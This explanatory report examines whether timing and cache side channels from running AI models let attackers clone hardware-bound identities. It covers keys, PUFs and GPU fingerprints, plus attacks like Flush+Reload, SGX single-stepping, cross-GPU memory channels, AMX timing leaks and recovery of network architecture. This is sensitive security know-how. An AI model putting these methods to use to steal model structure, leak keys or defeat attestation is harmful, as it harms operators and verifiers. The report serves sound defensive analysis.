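# Timing and cache leakage from AI execution, and whether it lets hardware-bound identity be cloned

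## What is a hardware-bound identity, and what would count as cloning it?

A hardware-bound identity is one that a system can prove only by using a particular physical device. Bank cards and phones already carry such identities. In AI, engineers and policy researchers want to use them to tie a model to the chip that runs it, to give software agents credentials that attackers cannot steal, and to check which country an exported chip is in.

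Running chips also leak information through how long a program takes and how it uses memory. Both depend on what the program computes and on the chip, and outsiders can often measure them. Security engineers call this a *side channel*, meaning a physical or timing effect of a computation that carries information its designers did not mean to output. If an identity is based on how a chip behaves, and that behaviour leaks, someone who collects enough leaked information may be able to impersonate the chip. The amount they need depends on what the identity is based on.

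Suppose a hospital pays for answers from a medical model, and the contract names one chip in one data centre that will compute them. The hospital, which is the *verifier*, first *enrols* the chip by recording its key or fingerprint for later checks. When an answer arrives over the network after some weeks, the hospital wants to know whether it came from the enrolled chip or from a copy of the model running on a cheaper machine elsewhere.

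A model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, are a file that anyone who holds it can copy bit for bit. The copy behaves like the original, apart from random sampling and small rounding differences between kinds of hardware, and it has the same hash (a short digest that changes if the file changes). So neither the content of an answer nor a hash of the weights will settle whether the answer came from the original or a copy. A unique identity has to depend on something that is not copied with the file. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for software agents, that two deployments of the same weights share one model-level identity, and that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds that cloning a model does not by itself give the cloner another agent's private key.

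### The hardware

Most of the arithmetic in current AI systems happens on graphics processing units (GPUs). An NVIDIA GPU consists largely of many copies of one compute unit, the *streaming multiprocessor* (SM). The H200, a data-centre GPU, has 132 SMs.

A *cache* is a small, fast memory between the processor and the larger, slower main memory. If a program asks for data that the cache holds, it gets a *cache hit* and the data come quickly. Otherwise it gets a *cache miss* and has to wait. When two programs share a cache, each can push the other's data out of it, so one program can learn something about what the other has been doing by timing its own requests for data.

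A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor mode meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, describes a version in which the hardware encrypts data before placing them in a reserved region of memory that outside programs cannot read. Encryption alone does not hide how long a program runs or when it accesses memory. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind several of these standards, acknowledges in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a malicious host can still infer what happens inside a TEE through subtle leakage.

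### A stored key

The oldest basis for such an identity is a secret number, called a private key, that stays inside the chip. The manufacturer or the chip itself creates it along with a matching public key. To check the chip, the verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the verifier tests the signature with the public key. The manufacturer issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a real device. A key that signs statements about the chip and the software it runs is called an *attestation key*.

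Most proposals for giving AI agents a hardware identity take this approach. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) describes a worldwide registry in which an agent's identity is tied to a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Most modern PCs have a TPM, which holds keys and signs with them. To enrol an agent under the April 2026 version, a registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the TPM's built-in key, confirms that no other identity already uses that TPM, and then encrypts a secret so that only that TPM can decrypt it.

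The April version claimed that such a key "cannot be extracted, cloned, or transferred". By late October Drake had softened this to say that protected keys can "resist extraction and cloning". The later text also separates physical scarcity from protection of the key against theft, which people tend to confuse when they talk about "hardware". Physical scarcity means that a person who wants a thousand identities must buy a thousand chips. A virtual TPM, which a cloud operator creates in software, may protect its key well, but the operator can always create another one.

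*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to prove that it runs an authorised model and policy. This document and Drake's are both individual Internet-Drafts, which are working papers submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and neither is an IETF standard. Drake's is labelled "Experimental", and the newest form of its TPM enrolment step has run only as a proof of concept on four TPMs.

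*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) offers a more detailed design, not yet fully implemented, that grades keys by how well the machine protects them. Level 0 keys are kept in ordinary software, level 1 keys in a keystore without hardware isolation, level 2 keys in a dedicated security chip beside unprotected host software, and level 3 keys in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code. Every signature includes a counter that must increase. If it doesn't, the service treats this as a sign of cloning and revokes the key. The counter is useful, but it reveals cloning only after both the genuine device and the copy have been used.

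The argument for binding identity to hardware is that software credentials can remain valid on a machine that someone has tampered with. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that a signed hardware report solves this problem because it ties a measurement of the running software to one platform. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that putting the key in hardware shifts the attack from reading the key to persuading the agent to use it.

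### A physically unclonable function

A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) is a circuit whose outputs depend on both its inputs and random manufacturing variation in that one chip. The simplest example uses SRAM, an ordinary type of memory. SRAM cells settle at 0 or 1 when they receive power, and tiny imbalances between their transistors make most of them tend toward one value. The pattern over thousands of cells is largely the same each time a chip starts, but differs from chip to chip. An input and the output it produces are together called a *challenge-response pair*.

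*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) distinguishes weak PUFs, which offer few challenge-response pairs and mostly serve to regenerate a key, from strong PUFs, which offer so many that a verifier can challenge the chip directly. Both are attractive because no key is stored in permanent memory, where someone could read it. To protect a model, the device derives a key from the PUF's response and uses it to unlock the weights. One scheme in the survey instead ties some of the model's internal scaling parameters to the PUF, so that the model is accurate only on authorised devices. Li and Merchant point out that encryption alone leaves a decryption key on the device, and that a watermark can prove theft afterwards but cannot prevent copying.

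The "unclonable" in "physically unclonable function" (PUF) is better read as a design goal. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that nobody, including the manufacturer, can clone a PUF or predict its behaviour. Li and Merchant, who favour the technology, still list attacks that build a predictive model of the PUF among the tests that software-operated designs need.

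### A fingerprint read from timing

The third basis is the measured behavior of ordinary parts of the chip, so it needs no special circuit or secret. A probe program takes the measurement, and the verifier compares it with an earlier one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a probe in which each SM in turn follows a chain of memory addresses while counting clock cycles. The output is a table of delays with a row for each SM and a column for each memory region. The paper proposes this method for customers who rent GPUs and have no access to the manufacturer's own attestation.

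For export control, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) fingerprints a GPU by making its SMs race to increment a shared counter and recording the order in which they reach it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had recommended verifying a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to reply. NVIDIA has piloted software that infers a chip's country this way, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that one popular version of the method relies on the GPU proving its identity with a cryptographic key. Tee and Happel want to replace that key with a fingerprint because an owner with physical access might extract the key.

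Some advocates call such measurements biometrics for machines and liken them to an iris scan. The comparison is fair in that the differences between chips come from chance variation in manufacture. But it also suggests that each chip is unique, which has to be established by measuring many chips of the same model. It also leaves out noise. Repeated measurements of one chip never agree exactly, and two chips that differ by less than this variation, called the *noise floor*, look the same.

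### What goes into a trace

A *trace* is a recorded series of side-channel observations, such as access times or cache hits, over one run. The whole pattern that a run shows in timing, cache and memory behaviour is its *execution fingerprint*, and four things contribute to it:

- the workload, meaning which model runs and on what input;
- the software stack, meaning the drivers and libraries that turn the model into instructions;
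- the chip;
- noise, from temperature, other programs and the clock itself.

The *workload fingerprint* is the part of the signal that identifies which model or task is running. The *device fingerprint* is the part that distinguishes one physical chip from others of the same type. People who study leaks want the workload fingerprint, while people who build identities want the device fingerprint. An attacker trying to learn a model's *structure* (its layer types, sizes and order, but not its weights) looks for what changes when the model changes, and treats the chip's peculiarities as a nuisance. A verifier runs the same probe every time, so that only the chip and the noise can vary.

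A leak about one contribution therefore need not reveal anything about another. Learning from a trace that a model has 48 layers, for example, would not help a different chip pass the hospital's check. The contributions also interact. A slow path between one SM and one region of memory shows in a trace only if the workload uses that path, so a trace of ordinary inference captures only the parts of the device fingerprint that the workload exercises. Some timing features that seem specific to one chip are also shared by its whole product line. On NVIDIA's B200, which is built from two pieces of silicon, Alpay and Alpay measured a delay of about 30 cycles when an SM on one piece reads memory attached to the other. This delay identifies the chip as a B200 but can't distinguish it from other B200s, because they all have the two-piece design.

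Cryptographers use *min-entropy*, a secret's unpredictability in bits, to measure how much a partial leak helps an attacker. If the best single guess is right with probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p. A random 128-bit key has 128 bits of min-entropy. A thief who learns 28 of those bits must still guess the other 100, which is infeasible. A partial leak of a fingerprint can do more damage, because if neighbouring SMs tend to have similar delays, each leaked table entry also narrows down the entries that did not leak.

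### Five ways to defeat the identity

A *physical clone* is a second device that behaves like the first. To make one, a counterfeiter has to reproduce the first device's random physical variation, which means controlling manufacture more finely than the original factory did. Buying another unit of the same product and copying all the first device's software onto it would not reproduce that variation.

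An *emulator*, also called a mathematical clone, is software that predicts the device's answers well enough to pass for it. It needs data about the device, either many challenge-response pairs or a leaked set of measurements, and some regularity that makes answers to new challenges predictable from those data. Often it must also be fast. The central condition of Tee and Happel's scheme is that an adversary without live access to the chip cannot compute the fingerprint in the expected time, even with the probe's code and other GPUs' answers. They have not shown that this condition holds, and they say that doing so would probably take several rounds of attempted attacks.

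A *copied key* is a perfect copy that works on any computer, and making one requires only the key's bits. Side channels could leak such a secret. For example, DeepAttest, a system built by Chen and colleagues, lets a device run only models whose weights contain a secret mark, which the device checks inside a TEE. They warn that a side-channel attack on the TEE could reveal the mark and help an attacker forge it. They call the mark a fingerprint, but it is a stored secret and, like a key, can be copied if it leaks.

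*Replay* means passing a check by resending an old answer. It works only if the verifier repeats a question, so the usual defence is to ask a new one each time. This is easy with a key, because the verifier can generate a random number and check the signature on it mathematically. With a fingerprint, the verifier can recognise only the answers it measured at enrolment. Tee and Happel therefore record each GPU's response to a set of random seeds before sale and use an unused seed from that set for each later check, so the number of questions is finite.

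In a *relay* attack, the attacker forwards the question to the real device elsewhere and passes on its reply. This requires access to the device and a fast connection, but no knowledge of the device. Keys and fingerprints are equally vulnerable because the reply is genuine. The main defence is to time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the responder within about 100 km. Timing works well if the chip answers instantly, but the fingerprint of Tee and Happel takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. A one per cent variation in that time would hide the delay from relaying to a device some 2,900 km away.

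One way to tell cloning from other attacks is to disconnect the genuine device and send a new challenge. A physical clone, a good emulator or a copied key will still answer. A replay attack fails because it has no recorded answer to the new challenge, and a relay fails because it can no longer reach the device. Malware that gets the real key to sign on the legitimate machine is easily confused with cloning, but it also stops working once the device is disconnected. Drake says explicitly that hardware binding does not prevent this kind of misuse.

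### Where the attacker stands

What an attacker can collect depends on their position. A *remote user* sends requests and sees the answers and when they arrive, though network delays make the timing less precise.

A *tenant sharing the machine* runs their own programs on it without special privileges and can time the shared caches and memory. In Alpay and Alpay's scheme, the honest verifier is in the tenant's position and the operator is the adversary, who may swap the GPU, move the job or misstate the location. But if a tenant can take the fingerprint without privileges, the next customer who rents the same card can take it too.

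The *machine operator* controls the operating system, the drivers and the schedule. Li and Merchant note that this operator may be able to query a software-operated PUF repeatedly, alter its voltage or timing, record and replay its responses, or tamper with the enrolment data. TEEs are designed to resist this attacker. Ganesan's threat model excludes anyone with administrator rights on a developer's computer. In the cloud, it includes an attacker who controls the software image but not the underlying hardware.

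A *person with physical access* can open the package and attack the silicon. Tee and Happel cite focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as possible tools for extracting keys, and note that NVIDIA's confidential-computing design does not aim to resist such advanced attacks. In export control, the worry is that the person trying to deceive the verifier is the chip's owner, who also operates it and can take it apart without time pressure.

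## How do timing and cache behaviour leak from a running AI workload?

When two programs share hardware, such as a cache, one program (the attacker) can often learn something about the other (the victim) by timing its own requests. The attacker never reads the victim's data directly. What it can learn depends on which hardware they share and how precisely it can time its requests.

### Shared CPU caches

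Each core in a CPU has its own small caches, called L1 and L2, and all the cores share a larger last-level cache. Caches hold data in blocks called lines, usually 64 bytes long. A line's address determines which small group of slots, called a *set*, it can occupy. When a set is full, a new line replaces an old one.

*Flush+Reload* works when the attacker and the victim share a page of memory. This is common, because operating systems keep a single copy of a software library that several programs use. The attacker removes one line of the library from the cache, waits briefly, and measures how long it takes to read that line again. A fast read means that the victim ran the code or read the data in that line during the wait, which brought it back into the cache.

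*Prime+Probe* needs no shared memory. The attacker fills a cache set with their own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the victim used an address in the same set and pushed the attacker's data out. This is less precise, because many addresses share each set and the attacker can't tell which of them the victim used.

In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) combined Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe to recover text from language models running on ordinary laptops and desktops. A language model outputs numbers that represent *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A routine called the detokenizer looks up each number in a table to find the text. This lookup happens on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU, and different tokens are stored at different places in the table. Flush+Reload on the detokenizer's code shows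 when a lookup happens, and Prime+Probe shows which cache sets the lookup accessed.

Suppose the hospital's medical model runs on a workstation, and another program on that machine takes both measurements at regular intervals. A simplified record, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Interval | Time to reload the detokenizer's code (cycles) | Cache set that became slow | Interpretation |
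|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | none | no token |
| 2 | 61 | 17 | a token from set 17 |
| 3 | 208 | none | no token |
| 4 | 58 | 42 | a token from set 42 |
| 5 | 63 | 17 | a token from set 17 |
| 6 | 215 | none | no token |

The reload times fall into two groups, one near 60 cycles and one near 210, so any threshold between them separates hits from misses. The record shows three tokens. The first and third may be the same word, or different words whose table entries share a cache set. An L1 cache typically has 64 sets, and a modern model may have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so a single set would leave about 2,000 candidates. Real lookups touch more than one set, which reduces the number of candidates, but noise increases it again. Weiss and colleagues therefore grouped similar patterns into symbols and trained a second language model to turn sequences of symbols into likely text.

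The attacker is an ordinary program without special privileges, but it has to run on the same physical core as the detokenizer. Many CPUs allow this through simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs run on one core at the same time and share its L1 cache. The attacker must also learn which cache patterns correspond to which tokens in that process. In one widely used library, the layout of the table can change every time the program starts. The patterns are therefore specific to one run of one program and would be useless for recognising the chip.

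### Interrupting a protected program

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) block some of these routes. Intel's version, SGX, runs protected code in regions called *enclaves*, which cannot share memory pages with other programs. Park, Kong and colleagues note in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that this rules out Flush+Reload. They add that attacks on the last-level cache are also weaker on modern Intel server chips, because that cache no longer keeps a copy of everything in the cores' own caches.

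The machine's operator can also *single-step* the enclave. SGX relies on the operating system to manage memory and to handle interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current program and handle another task. The operator sets a timer so that an interrupt arrives just after the enclave resumes. The enclave completes one instruction, then the processor saves the enclave's state and hands control to the operating system. The operator then resumes the enclave and repeats the process. The operator can't see the instruction or its data, but can record how long each step took and which page of memory it used.

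This technique is difficult because an instruction may take only a few cycles, while the arrival time of an interrupt varies by far more. *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) explains how SGX-Step, the standard research tool for the technique, solves this problem. The tool changes a bookkeeping bit in the operating system's memory tables, which forces the processor through a slow internal routine before it can finish the next instruction. The instruction then lasts long enough for an interrupt from a coarse timer to arrive during it. The same bit shows afterwards whether the enclave made any progress.

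Park and colleagues single-stepped neural networks inside SGX enclaves on a desktop computer and collected traces averaging about 4 million delays with one of the software libraries they tested. Many instructions take similar times, so a single delay is not very informative, but over a long series each routine in the library produces a characteristic pattern and each loop repeats its pattern a certain number of times. They used these patterns to recover the layout of the networks.

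Even this method is noisy, because some interrupts arrive too early to record an instruction and others arrive so late that they record several. Park and colleagues averaged fifty traces for each network they attacked, using the memory pages to line the traces up. They then rescaled every trace to the same mean and spread, which makes traces easier to compare but also removes any constant difference in speed that might have come from the individual chip.

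Single-stepping also works on AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE that protects whole virtual machines. In *Lost in the Pages* (2025), the attacker controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and uses it to pause the victim after each instruction. This slows the machine so much that the attacker turns stepping on only while the target program is running.

Intel responded with AEX-Notify, which preloads the data that the next instruction needs, so that the instruction finishes too quickly for reliable single-stepping. Dutly and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes succeed without stepping through every instruction. They timed interrupts to arrive only after a minimum number of instructions, so that a longer branch of the program produced a different number of interrupts from a shorter one. They counted these interrupts while an enclave protected by AEX-Notify was signing,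 and used the counts to recover its private signing key, the kind of secret that a key-based identity depends on.

### Contention inside and between GPUs

How much of a GPU two customers share depends on how the operator divides it. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on the same streaming multiprocessors (SMs) at once. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature gives each customer a separate group of SMs.

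*Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) examines the part of an SM that handles memory requests. Under MPS, an unprivileged attacker can keep this unit so busy that a neighbour's program runs tens to hundreds of times slower. One *warp*, a group of 32 threads that run together, is enough to do this. The paper also recovers a complete 128-bit encryption key from the timing of memory requests that contend for this unit. MIG stops the slowdown attack because the two programs no longer share any SMs.

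However, MIG partitions still share other parts of the system. *PAGE404* (2026) studies NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU through a fast link. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each page of the CPU's memory, and the driver moves frequently used pages closer to the GPU. Customers in separate MIG partitions share the counters and the driver, so one customer can time these moves to infer what another is doing. For example, the delay reveals when another customer calls the driver to start a new program on the GPU. The paper also infers some information about the CPU workloads of a customer who runs nothing on the GPU.

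Some GPUs serve several customers by switching rapidly between their programs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), describes an attack called Leaky DNN, which works out the dimensions of a model's layers from the delays around these switches. It also describes Spy in the GPU-box, in which a program on one GPU competes for cache space on another and gathers information about the model running there.

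Attacks between GPUs usually depend on a direct connection. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, lets one card access another's memory and cache. PCIe is the more general connection between a GPU and the rest of the computer. Two cards behind the same PCIe switch share its capacity, so heavy traffic from one delays the other. An attacker watching such a link can see when data move and roughly how much, but not individual addresses.

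### A channel through the host's memory

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a timing channel that remains even when two customers each have a whole GPU and no NVLink connects the GPUs. Both GPUs still exchange data with the computer's main memory, and their requests can meet at the same memory controller, the circuit that serves that memory.

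The attacker reserves a block of main memory and runs a small program on their own GPU that repeatedly reads from the block and times the reads. The reads take longer when the victim's GPU is writing to main memory. The attacker needs no administrator rights, sends nothing to the victim's model, and accesses only their own data.

The delay depends more on how widely the victim spreads its data across memory than on how much data it moves. When a GPU writes to main memory, a unit called the IOMMU translates the address the GPU uses into a physical one. The IOMMU stores recent translations, but if the victim touches many different pages, it has to look up new ones in tables in main memory, and these lookups compete with the attacker's reads. When the victim wrote at a constant 4 gigabytes per second, reusing a small region of memory produced almost no signal, while writing across a large region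 delayed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds. The effect levelled off once the region exceeded roughly 24 mebibytes.

Song and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. On a two-processor server, they moved the victim to a different memory controller. A victim on the same controller added 336 nanoseconds to the normal read time of 845 nanoseconds, while one on the other controller added 0.3. This shows convincingly that the two GPUs must share a controller for the signal to appear. They also switched off the IOMMU's translation, which removed the signal, and switching it back on restored it. This result is weaker evidence that lookups cause the delay, because switching off the IOMMU may change other parts of the path, and they could run this test on only one of their three machines.

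They then used the channel to watch language models that were partly stored in main memory. The delay stays high while such a model is generating text, so how long it stays high indicates the length of the answer. When they controlled the lengths of the answers, the rank correlation between estimated and actual lengths was 0.99. When the model decided when to stop, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

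Length can also reveal whether a model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. Song and colleagues distinguished refusals from answers with 95.5 per cent balanced accuracy on the smallest model they tested, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a larger model from the same family, two runs gave 65 and 82 per cent, and a third failed. The method didn't work on Mistral-7B, because that model answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

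These figures assume that the attacker can tell where one answer ends and the next begins, but this failed for about a third of the victim processes. Answers less than about a second apart merged into one. The attack also needs main memory to be under load, which the attacker can create, and needs the victim to write to main memory steadily at more than about 2 gigabytes per second. A standard server setup, vLLM with LMCache, writes in short bursts, and the attacker did no better than chance against it in any of four configurations. Even where the attack worked, it usually sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a crude measure of how busy the machine was.

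Two customers who cooperate can also send messages between their GPUs. A program on one GPU alternately writes and pauses, while a program on the other times its reads. Engineers call this a *covert channel*. Song and colleagues reached 20 bits per second with few or no errors, fast enough to send a 128-bit key in about six and a half seconds. The sender could use the channel to smuggle out a key it already has, but not to obtain one.

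### GATEBLEED: a matrix unit that has to wake up

Contention requires two programs to use the hardware at nearly the same time. Hardware can also leak information when a program changes its state, because a later program can detect the change.

Intel's recent server CPUs contain a matrix unit called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which speeds up the multiplications that neural networks need. To save electricity, the chip cuts power to this unit when it has been idle, which is called *power gating*. The next multiplication must then wait for the power to return. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that AMX shuts down in stages that Intel had not documented. A single multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit is warm, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after successively longer idle periods. On their machine, 20,000 cycles is about 10 microseconds.

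They checked several other explanations. The stages remained when they turned off Turbo Boost, which raises the processor's speed automatically, and when they fixed the processor's frequency. The stages also appeared for an instruction that doesn't read from memory, so the cache could not be responsible. Changing the numbers being multiplied made no difference. Power measurements also supported the explanation, as the processor's consumption fell step by step from about 142 watts with AMX warm to 138.5 watts with it fully off. The five delays appear to follow from the design of the unit, so they would identify the type of chip at best.

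An attacker on the same core as a model can time their own AMX multiplications to learn whether the model has used AMX recently. A slow multiplication means it has not. The effect is also visible when the model runs inside an SGX enclave. A remote user can't time the AMX unit directly, but may notice the delay in the model's response.

Knowing when a model used AMX can reveal something about its input if the amount of work depends on the input. Some models stop early when they are confident of their answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early stop is a clue that the input was in that data. Guessing whether an input was in the training data is called *membership inference*. Kalyanapu and colleagues guessed correctly 81 per cent of the time on a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12. They identified 78 per cent of the training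 examples and wrongly labelled 16 per cent of the other inputs as training examples.

Part of that signal could come from the skipped layers, which would shorten the computation on any hardware. In a second experiment that separates the two effects better, Kalyanapu and colleagues used a small image classifier that took essentially the same time whether it stopped early or ran in full. They timed an AMX multiplication afterwards and could still tell which had happened in 99.72 per cent of 20,000 trials.

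Their third target was a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each input to one or a few of several subnetworks, called experts. Which expert the model picks depends on the input, so the choice reveals something about it. The test model had two experts, one with 24 layers and one with fewer. Accuracy depended heavily on the difference between them:

| Difference in layers | Correct identification of the expert |
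|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
| 7 | 98% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 46% |

The 46 per cent result for small differences is no better than tossing a coin, although Kalyanapu and colleagues describe the leak as significant even there. Many mixture-of-experts models have experts of equal size, including Mixtral, on which they based their test. The headline figure of 100 per cent therefore applies to a favourable case, and the trend in the table gives little reason to expect the attack could tell equal-sized experts apart. Intel confirmed the underlying timing effect, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that addresses the longest delays.

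### THOR: multiplying by zero is faster

Several of the same researchers had already found another leak in AMX. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) showed that the unit works faster when the numbers it multiplies include zeros. A program with 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when none of the numbers in the operand were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were.

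This is compatible with GATEBLEED's finding that the numbers being processed don't affect timing, because the two papers measured different things. How long the unit has been idle determines which stage it is in, and zeros change how quickly it then does its work. Dizani and colleagues could measure the effect of zeros clearly only when the unit was cold.

The attacker in THOR sends inputs to a model and times the replies. Changing an input from zero to another number makes the calculation take longer, unless the matching weight is zero, because then the product is zero either way. A single timing is too noisy to show whether a weight is zero, so the attacker sends many random inputs and keeps a score for each weight. Dizani and colleagues correctly identified which of 64 weights were zero after 50 minutes.

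The attack targeted a single-layer network, while a modern language model has billions of weights spread over many layers. The method also reveals only which weights are zero, not the values of the others.

### Noise, location, clocks and batching

Averaging reduces random noise, but the number of measurements needed grows quickly as the signal shrinks. On the network that Kalyanapu and colleagues used, response times had a standard deviation of about 30,000 cycles. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single response would reveal a 20,000-cycle delay only about 63 per cent of the time. Averaging n independent responses divides the noise by √n, so 100 responses reduce it to about 3,000 cycles and make the delay obvious. AVX-512, an older vector unit in Intel's chips, has a wake-up delay of only about 150 cycles. Averaging 1,000 responses would still leave about 950 cycles of noise, which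 is consistent with the team's failure to detect that delay over the same network.

Averaging doesn't help when the baseline drifts. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's baseline read time moved by 250 to 400 nanoseconds over a minute, several times the 80-nanosecond signal. They corrected for this by comparing each reading with others taken at nearly the same time. That correction would make it harder to recognise a particular machine from the readings, because subtracting the baseline would also remove much of what distinguishes that machine.

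A more basic obstacle is that each channel requires the attacker to share a particular component with the victim, such as a core, an SM or a memory controller. A cloud customer usually can't choose their neighbours, but an operator can place programs wherever they like, which is one reason operators can collect much finer traces than customers.

The attacker also needs a clock fine enough for the signal. Programs on the CPU that Kalyanapu and colleagues tested can read a counter that advances every half a nanosecond. Web browsers deliberately provide a much coarser clock. A step of 5 microseconds would hide an ordinary cache miss of about 200 cycles, or 0.1 microseconds, but not the longest AMX delay, which lasts 10 microseconds. The sampling rate matters too. Song and colleagues' probe took about 800 readings per second on an idle machine, but only about 340 when the victim was busy.

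AI systems often process many items at once, which mixes their traces. *I Know What You Said* (2025) recovers text from the cache activity of local language models, and finds that the words of a user's prompt appear in scrambled order because the model processes them in parallel. The words of the answer are easier to put in order because the model generates them one at a time. Traces are also harder to separate when a server handles several users at once. When two answers were in progress at the same time, Song and colleagues' detector found only two separate periods of activity in sixty requests. But batching can also leak information. Kalyanapu and colleagues point out that ggml, a common library for running models, uses AMX only when it processes more than one item at a time, so the AMX unit's state can reveal whether a request was processed alone.

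## What do leaked traces reveal about a model, and what do they leave out?

Timing and cache traces reveal a model's structure much more readily than its weights. The structure determines which routines a program calls and how many times each loop runs, and an attacker can often count or time these. The weights are the numbers that the loops process, and most hardware takes the same time to process them whatever their values.

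### From loop counts to layer sizes

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices. In a fully connected layer, where every input affects every output, the program multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights whose dimensions are those of the layer. Large matrices don't fit in a cache, so software libraries cut them into blocks of a fixed size and loop over the blocks. A bigger layer needs more passes through the loop, so an attacker who counts the passes and knows the block size can estimate the layer's size.

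*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) uses cache timing to recover the structure of image-recognition networks running on a CPU. The attacker runs a program on the same processor as the victim and knows which mathematical library the victim uses. With Flush+Reload, the attacker detects calls to three routines in that library: two that copy blocks into a buffer and one that multiplies them. The order of the calls shows where each loop begins and ends.

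Suppose a matrix has m rows and the library handles P rows per pass. The loop then runs i times, where i is m/P rounded up. The count alone leaves P possible values for m, but timing narrows them down. OpenBLAS, one of the two libraries they attacked, avoids a very small final block by dividing the last stretch into two equal blocks, each usually smaller than P. A smaller block takes proportionally less time, so:

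m = (i − 2) × P + 2 × P × (time of the last pass ÷ time of a normal pass)

As an invented example, let P be 100. If the attacker counts five passes and the last takes 80 per cent as long as a normal one, then m is 3 × 100 + 2 × 80, or 460. Similar steps give the other dimensions.

For convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, the library also rearranges the image into a matrix with D × R² rows, where D is the number of filters in the previous layer and R is the width of the filters in this one. If the attacker measures 576 rows and the previous layer had 64 filters, R² is 9 and the filters are three pixels wide.

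The method gives only a range when a dimension is less than twice the block size, because no pass then handles a full block. Arithmetic can often determine the exact value. In one layer of the ResNet-50 network, the attack could only narrow a dimension to between 68 and 384. That dimension had to be the previous layer's size, which the attack measured as 118, multiplied by a square number. Four times 118 is more than 384, so the multiplier had to be 1.

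With OpenBLAS, Yan and colleagues reduced the candidate architectures for the 16-layer network VGG-16 from more than 10³⁵ to 16, and for ResNet-50 from more than 10⁴⁶ to 512. More candidates remained with Intel's MKL library, 64 for VGG-16 and 6,144 for ResNet-50, because it treats small matrices differently. Some ambiguity would remain even without noise, because a network can shrink an image either with a separate pooling layer or by moving its filters in larger steps, and both produce matrices of the same size.

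The starting figures depend on what Yan and colleagues counted. They assumed that the attacker already knew the number and types of layers, and they allowed only common sizes, such as filter counts in multiples of 64. A model with an unusual layer size would fall outside their list. Still, an attacker can train and compare 16 candidates, but not 10³⁵.

### Recovering structure from inside an enclave

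Cache Telepathy needs a cache that attacker and victim share, and it works only on models that multiply matrices in a known way. In work presented at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Park and colleagues avoided both conditions by single-stepping the model inside an SGX enclave. Their attacker controls the operating system, can run the model repeatedly and knows which library and version it uses, but doesn't need physical access to the machine.

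The attacker first single-steps 300 random networks of their own and uses the traces to train a classifier, which identifies the library function that was running from a stretch of delays. Different kinds of layer call different functions, so the sequence of functions reveals the number and types of layers. A second model divides some functions into short runs of instructions and counts how often each run repeats. In Darknet, one of the libraries, the routine that adds a constant to each output of a fully connected layer repeats its inner step once per output, so the number of repeats is the size of the layer.

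Park and colleagues tested the attack on 100 other random networks in each of three libraries:

| Library | Average share of the structure recovered | Worst network | Size of max-pooling windows correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% | 71% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% | 58% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% | 72% |

The averages are the shares of components (layer types and settings) that the attack got right, so a network reconstructed with a score of 97 per cent usually contains a mistake. The attack found the correct number of layers every time. It did worst on max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window of an image. In Darknet, only one function reveals the size of that window. Several functions reveal most other settings, so an error in reading one can be corrected from another.

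The test networks came from the same 24 templates as the training networks, which probably improved the results. But two small, well-known networks that didn't fit the templates, LeNet and VGG-7, were also recovered with only a few errors. The main Darknet tests included no attention layers, the characteristic part of the transformers behind current language models, so the results are strong evidence about image networks but weak evidence about language models.

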